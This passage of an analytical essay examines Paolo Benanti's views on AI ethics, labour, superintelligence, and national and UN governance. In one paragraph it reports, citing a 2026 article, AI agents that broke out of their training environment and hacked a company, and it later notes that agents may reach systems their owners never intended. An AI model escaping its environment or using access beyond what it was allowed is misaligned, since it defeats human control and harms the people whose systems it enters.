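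Polarisation is a related worry. In *The Collapse of Babel*, as Omnes summarizes it, Benanti argues that algorithms reinforce people's own ideas and discard those of others, so people talk to each other less and know less about what the other side thinks.

His main argument about work uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find intellectual tasks easier than simple physical ones. He told Omnes that a calculator that does square roots costs one euro, but a robotic hand that can pick up a teaspoon and stir coffee costs at least €150,000. He therefore expects the best-paid jobs, such as banking, to go before manual ones such as metalworking. He thinks that if politicians handle this badly, the social tension could damage democracy. At Trento he added that AI won't raise productivity without education and training.

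The paradox supports only part of this claim, because it is about the kind of task, and pay is a poor guide to that. Call-centre workers and data-entry clerks earn far less than bankers but also work almost entirely with words and numbers, while surgeons are well paid and work with their hands. Office jobs may well be at greater risk than manual ones, but that doesn't mean the best-paid will go first.

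Benanti also worries about who will own the gains from AI. Comunicaffe's *Trieste Coffee Experts, Father Paolo Benanti* (2026) quotes him telling the coffee trade that AI is already deciding "who controls the fruits of our work". That September, Kathpress reported, he gave the example of phones. People may pay €1,000 or more for one, but they own only the hardware and license the software, so the company can still dictate how they use it.

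His firmest limit is on lethal decisions. In the *Transformer* essay he writes that AI must never make them in war, in the justice system or in healthcare, and that taking a life or depriving someone of liberty "must remain a human burden". Emergency triage by AI could come close to breaking this rule on a busy night. Weapons also raise the problem of the deferential reviewer again, since a soldier with seconds to approve a target may approve whatever the machine suggests.

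### Superintelligence and extinction

Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, became a prominent subject for Benanti fairly late. In December 2023 he told Vatican media that AI should serve the common good and not be a mere instrument of power (republished by Periódico Avenida, 2023). A month later he discussed governance with AP. When Heuer asked him about "super AI", he talked mostly about people who might worship it. He called machine consciousness a hypothetical problem and said that AI's effects on labour, equality and access to energy and water were much more urgent.

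By December 2025 his position was more demanding. In the *Transformer* essay he calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems, and says people must not develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that they can build it safely and keep it under control. This is a change of emphasis, because his earlier warnings were mostly about what people would do with AI. Even in this essay, he doesn't mention human extinction.

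In 2026 he partly returned to his older theme. Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown* quotes Pope Leo's warning that humanity "must neither be replaced nor surpassed", and Benanti's comment that the pope treats computation as "a moral question of the highest order". In September, the heads of several AI companies publicly warned about the technology. Zazoom's *L’apocalisse con l’AI quanto c’è da fidarsi degli allarmi delle Big Tech* (2026) reproduces an Italian headline from that week in which Benanti says he is more afraid of natural stupidity. Kathpress reported the same line six days later and added that he fears the people who control AI.

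This may lead him to underrate systems that act against their makers' intentions. Chakrabarti (2022), in *Less Terminator, more Kubrick's HAL 9000*, a letter to the *Financial Times*, hoped that existential risk would be on the agenda when religious leaders met in Hiroshima. Chakrabarti acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability but argued that the possible loss includes extinction. The danger now looks less speculative. Peck (2026), in *AI is slipping beyond human control, and experts are alarmed*, discusses AI agents that broke out of their training environment and hacked a technology company. A reader of the *Transformer* essay had a related complaint about Benanti's claim that machines lack the "divine spark" of the human soul. The reader wrote that nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we can't infer from the claim what AI will be unable to do.

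Some critics think the alarm is a distraction. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarizes Richard Seymour's argument that talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful and draws attention away from more urgent harms. Seymour adds that a language model has no intentions of its own. Even if that is true, a company whose systems have been hacked suffers the same damage whether or not the program had intentions.

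Benanti can answer part of the objection. His essay allows for machines that match humans on every functional test, so his view of the soul doesn't require him to expect little of AI. He could also say that a runaway system is still a human failure, because people built it, connected it to a network and released it before they could control it. That is a good argument for holding those people responsible, and his demand for proof of control before anyone builds superintelligence addresses the most extreme case.

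His coffee bean rule is harder to defend because it assumes that a system operates only where people put it. That is true of a bean sorter, but an AI agent with internet access may get into systems its owner never meant it to touch. A regulator would have to find out what such an agent can do and what it can reach, even if its official job is as harmless as sorting coffee.

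## What rules does he want for AI, and what did the bodies he served on achieve?

Benanti thinks the main political question about AI is who controls it. In his view, a few companies own the data, software and computers that everyone else depends on, and elected governments have too little say in what those companies do. Most of the rules he supports are meant to change that.

He illustrated the argument in an interview with Terzano (2022) for the magazine StartupItalia by comparing the modern "datalord" to a medieval landlord. The landlord let a poor peasant work the land in return for half the harvest, and the datalord lets people use online services in return for the valuable data they produce. Benanti said the early web was freer because people built their own sites. They then moved to free services from large companies, which he compared to the free peanuts that bars put out to make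 customers thirsty. He wanted this digital feudalism to be democratised.

The comparison between users and peasants describes dependence better than theft. A user loses nothing when a company stores their searches, whereas a peasant who gave up half the wheat had half as much to eat. One person's search history is worth very little until a company combines it with millions of others, so paying each user a few euros would leave the datalord about as powerful as before. Users would need some collective say over the combined data. This is presumably what Benanti meant by democratising it, though he didn't tell Terzano how that would work.

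He extends the argument to things people have paid for, using the example of a phone whose owner only licenses the software. In the same interview, according to Kathpress, he said that everyone is part of the game but doesn't decide the rules, and that democratic institutions are completely overwhelmed by the shift in power. This is a little too bleak, because the European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest phone companies to let owners delete most preinstalled apps and use rival app stores. The companies have therefore lost some control, although owners still only license the software.

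Benanti applied the argument to whole countries in *Colonialismo digitale* (2021), an article for the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano. He began with the 2015 student protests at the University of Cape Town against a statue of Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and colonialist who had donated the university's land. The protests prompted DeepMind researcher Shakir Mohamed, whose work Benanti had discussed on his blog in 2020, to ask what colonial habits survived in AI research. Benanti wrote that algorithmic discrimination and the hidden "ghost work" behind AI do not seem to be accidents. But he asked for "gentle" development, informed by the humanities and by faith, which seems hard for a legislator to turn into a rule.

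### Self-regulation and the encyclical

In June 2026 Benanti wrote an article in the journal *Nature* about *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. The Catholic news site Zeale quotes him as calling the encyclical "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf". He acknowledged that the pope has no legal authority over AI, but thought scientists should read the document because it identifies a structural problem that people still understate, which is that a few private companies make decisions about systems that billions of people use. He considers it a political matter to decide what those systems optimise for and whose values they contain.

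He called the American preference for letting companies regulate themselves "more an abdication of responsibility than governance". He also said that scientists who claim to be neutral are complicit.

Benanti makes a weaker argument about why the Church puts its full teaching authority behind a social question. He wrote that the reason is often that universities, parliaments and scientific academies have been unable or unwilling to deal with it, and he compared the encyclical with earlier ones that responded to Nazism and Stalinism. It would be fairer to say that secular institutions noticed the problem but have been slow to act on it. The UN advisory body on which he sat had already written in 2024 that AI was concentrating power and wealth on a global scale, and the EU had passed its AI Act the same year.

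Benanti told Decode39 that Leo XIV had chosen 15 May 2026 as the encyclical's date because it was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of industrial workers. He said Leo XIII had written it because the people who controlled the lives of millions of workers were accountable to no one, not to criticise steam engines.

He then applied three principles of Catholic social teaching to policy. The "universal destination of goods", the idea that the earth's goods are for everybody, means that a few companies can't treat data and platforms as exclusively theirs. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, requires democratic control over algorithms that affect a community. Human dignity makes automated surveillance a question of freedom rather than privacy.

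The second is the easiest to turn into a rule. For example, a city council could insist on voting before its housing office uses a program to rank applicants. The first is much harder, because a company's data may include private messages and medical details that nobody would want to make common property.

### From ethics to law

Benanti makes his most specific demands in the *Transformer* essay from late 2025. Besides calling for the limits on lethal decisions and superintelligence, he opposes social scoring and unwarranted mass surveillance. He wants binding international treaties with "red lines" that independent overseers enforce. He also says that AI's supply chain, including its energy, water and minerals, must be sustainable, and that the people who do its data work must be heard.

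Some of this is already law in Europe, where the AI Act has banned several kinds of social scoring since February 2025. A treaty would extend such limits to countries that have no equivalent, but terms like "social scoring" would need careful definition. A bank's credit score also reduces a person to a number, and few governments would agree to ban it. Negotiators would have to decide which scores to forbid, and the essay gives no guidance on that choice.

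Benanti makes these demands while also promoting the Rome Call, which is voluntary. He had already explained in the Terzano interview why he supports both. He said that engineers want to do good as well as earn a salary, and that ethics can use this to benefit both the company and society. When Terzano asked whether that was enough, he said no, because ethics appeals to people's consciences and society also needs laws as firmer guardrails.

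### The UN advisory body

The High-level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary group of experts. The UN Secretary-General gave it twelve months from 26 October 2023 to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. Benanti was an ordinary member. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and the Google executive James Manyika, although Omnes says Benanti chairs the UN's commission on AI.

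The UN body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. It found a "global governance deficit". It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. It also reported that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, though a footnote calls this a rough measure because most such clusters aren't much use for advanced AI. These figures support Benanti's concern about colonialism better than his own article did.

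They made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel to report every year on what AI can do and what its risks are, partly modelled on the UN's climate panel;
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year;
- an exchange where standards bodies could agree on definitions, since terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" have none;
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers;
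- a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data or skills;
- a framework for sharing and governing training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the rest together.

None of these would let the UN stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. The body considered an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but decided not to recommend one for now. It named some developments that might change that decision, such as the prospect of uncontrollable systems or signs of superintelligence. It also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late, which is a good argument against its decision to hold off on the agency.

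Member states included the first two recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they adopted that same month. The General Assembly passed the resolution formally creating the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, according to Fudan University. The UN says the panel has 40 experts. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and warned there that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

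CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, many more than had joined most earlier initiatives. It lists human rights, the protection of children and help for countries with less AI capacity among the recurring themes. But raising a theme falls well short of making a commitment. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so the meetings are also less frequent than the body wanted.

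The body can therefore fairly claim credit for two new UN institutions, but Benanti's own contribution is much harder to establish. The members said their report had "many authors" and represented a majority consensus, and that nobody was expected to endorse every point. Some passages resemble his views, such as a complaint that nobody is accountable for systems they don't understand, but this concern was common among people working on AI governance, and any of the 39 members could have raised it.

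Benanti's essay is clearly stricter on treaties and superintelligence than the report he helped produce. The report doesn't show whether he already wanted stricter rules in 2024 and lost the argument, or changed his mind afterwards.

### Italy's expert groups and the information commission

In Italy, Benanti first served on two groups working on national strategy. The first, a group of thirty experts chosen by the Ministry of Economic Development in 2018, published its proposals in 2020. The second, a committee of thirteen that he joined in 2023, helped write the 2024–2026 strategy, which covers research, public administration, business and training. These documents are also collective work, and a strategy binds companies much less than a law would because it is mostly a plan for spending and coordination. More recently he has chaired the ethics committee of the Labour Ministry's observatory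 on AI at work, according to Decode39.

Benanti leads the information commission, unlike the other bodies he has served on. His predecessor, Giuliano Amato, resigned after the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told reporters that appointing Amato had not been her idea. The episode shows how much a commission like this depends on the government it advises. Amato and Benanti were hardly rivals, since Amato had written the preface to Benanti's book *Human in the Loop*.

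Its main conclusion, Benanti told Omnes, was that journalists have a fundamental role in a democracy and can fulfil it only if there is a publishing industry able to pay them. He asked whether a journalist is simply someone who turns things into text. If so, a machine can do the job. If the journalist's job is to keep a democratic space open, a machine's ability to write well does little to show that it can do that job.

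Suppose a local newspaper sends a reporter to a council meeting, and a chatbot summarises the article for 10,000 people who never visit the newspaper's site. The newspaper loses the advertising income those readers would have brought in. If enough readers do this, the paper can no longer afford the reporter, and the chatbot has nothing to summarise. Labelling the summary as machine-written would not restore the lost income. To protect that income, the government would have to change who pays for the reporting, through copyright, compulsory licences or subsidies.

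Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 that deals with some of these subjects. It requires that the use of AI in the media not harm press freedom or pluralism, protects works made with AI only if they result from a human author's intellectual effort, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. It also lets AI developers mine text within the limits of existing copyright rules, which allow publishers to opt out. This overlap is weak evidence that the commission influenced the law. The text-mining rules, for example, came from a 2019 EU directive, before the commission existed.

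### Editors and algorithms

The commission's subject also explains Benanti's complaint that courts hold editors accountable but not social networks' algorithms. He told Omnes that the problem began with social networks and that AI's ability to write has added to it.

An obvious reply is that an editor can read every article before it appears, while a platform receives too many posts to check each one first. A platform that was liable for every post would probably delete anything that looked risky, including plenty of accurate criticism of powerful people.

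Benanti's argument still holds if he limits it to algorithmic recommendations. Suppose someone posts a false accusation against a doctor and 40 friends see it. The platform has only stored the post. If its algorithm then shows the post to two million strangers because angry people stay on the site longer, the platform is acting more like a newspaper that puts the accusation on its front page. A law could hold the company responsible only in the second case, at least after someone has reported the post.

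He exaggerates when he says that the algorithm is free of everything. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems and to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Courts can deal with other kinds of algorithm too. The Settimana News dossier describes Mary Louis, an American tenant who had paid her rent reliably for 16 years before a scoring program from the company SafeRent led to her rejection for a flat. She joined a lawsuit against SafeRent that ended in a favourable settlement. The dossier adds that such cases are often difficult to win. This supports a milder version of Benanti's complaint, that the law applies to algorithms but the people they harm may struggle to use it.

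### What politicians and popes did with his word

Pope Francis used "algor-ethics" in public before politicians did. The Rome Call for AI Ethics (2023) traces his first use to a November 2019 speech on children's dignity online. He used it again in a speech that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read for him on the day of the first Rome Call signing.

On 20 September 2023, Meloni raised algor-ethics at the UN General Assembly. She said the world needed to give the concept "practical application" and explained it as giving ethics to algorithms. She also called for global governance mechanisms and warned against treating AI as a zone without rules. Benanti became president of her government's information commission a little over three months later, so her office would have known of him. But he has reportedly complained about the reading of the concept that she gave, and she didn't say what applying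 it would involve.

The emphasis has moved under Pope Leo. Benanti told Decode39 that the central category of the whole encyclical is the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's term for a way of thinking that values control and efficiency above everything else. In the same interview he linked algor-ethics with the Rome Call of 2020 and presented the encyclical as the culmination of that work. He may be overstating his own work's contribution, since the technocratic paradigm comes from Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, three years before Benanti coined "algor-ethics".

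### Can anyone stop the race?

In January 2026, Omnes asked Benanti about the scientists who had called for a moratorium on AI. He said there was far too much money at stake, and that China and the United States were too competitive for either to trust the other to stop. He added that people used to talk about AI as science, where everyone benefits from a discovery, but now talk about it as a race that one side wins at the other's expense.

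He was probably right about the rivalry. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two countries moved further apart during the weeks when the UN was holding its first dialogue.

Yet only weeks earlier he had written in the *Transformer* essay that nobody should develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent. Those conditions are very close to the ones in the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. News reports named Benanti among the signatories. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, was a separate appeal for governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. He supports that idea in the essay, but it is less clear whether he signed the call.

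The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about what governments should do and the other is about what they will do, and a ban on superintelligence would leave most AI research alone. But a government that won't pause ordinary AI research for fear of losing to a rival has even more reason to fear losing the race to superintelligence.

The best solution is probably a treaty that doesn't depend on trust. The UN body discussed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has safeguards agreements with 182 states. It also explained that AI is harder to control because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. This is a serious problem for small systems, but inspectors could find the data centres that the largest systems still need, which use as much electricity as a city. Benanti's call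 for "independent oversight" would fit such a treaty, but he would have to say who may inspect what, and what happens when a country refuses.

### Does being an adviser make him less critical?

Benanti has spent years working with the people he wants to regulate. AP wrote in 2024 that some of Silicon Valley's top engineers and executives listened to him. The UN body included people from Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft was also one of the Rome Call's first signatories. An adviser in this position may soften his criticism to keep his access, and companies may benefit from being seen with him.

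Giovanni Tridente raises a related concern in the Settimana News dossier, in an article he wrote just before the encyclical came out. In May 2026 Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together several Vatican departments. Tridente thinks this took the subject away from a group too closely identified with one vocabulary and one network of advisers. He doesn't name Benanti, but says the best-known figure of the earlier period was a Franciscan. But the new period also has company connections. Tridente notes that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the speakers chosen to present the encyclical.

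Benanti's answer, in effect, is that companies contain people who want to do the right thing, so it is worth talking to them, but the law has to deal with the rest. He told Terzano this when discussing engineers and guardrails. His access doesn't seem to have softened his views over time. The *Nature* article is much more critical of self-regulation than anything in the Rome Call.

However, he tends to criticise types of company without naming specific ones. He doesn't say who the datalord is or which firm controls the phone. When he talked to Decode39 about computing power in "a few transnational private hands", the companies he named were Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce, as signatories of the Rome Call. A case in which he publicly told one of them to stop doing something would be a stronger answer to the objection.
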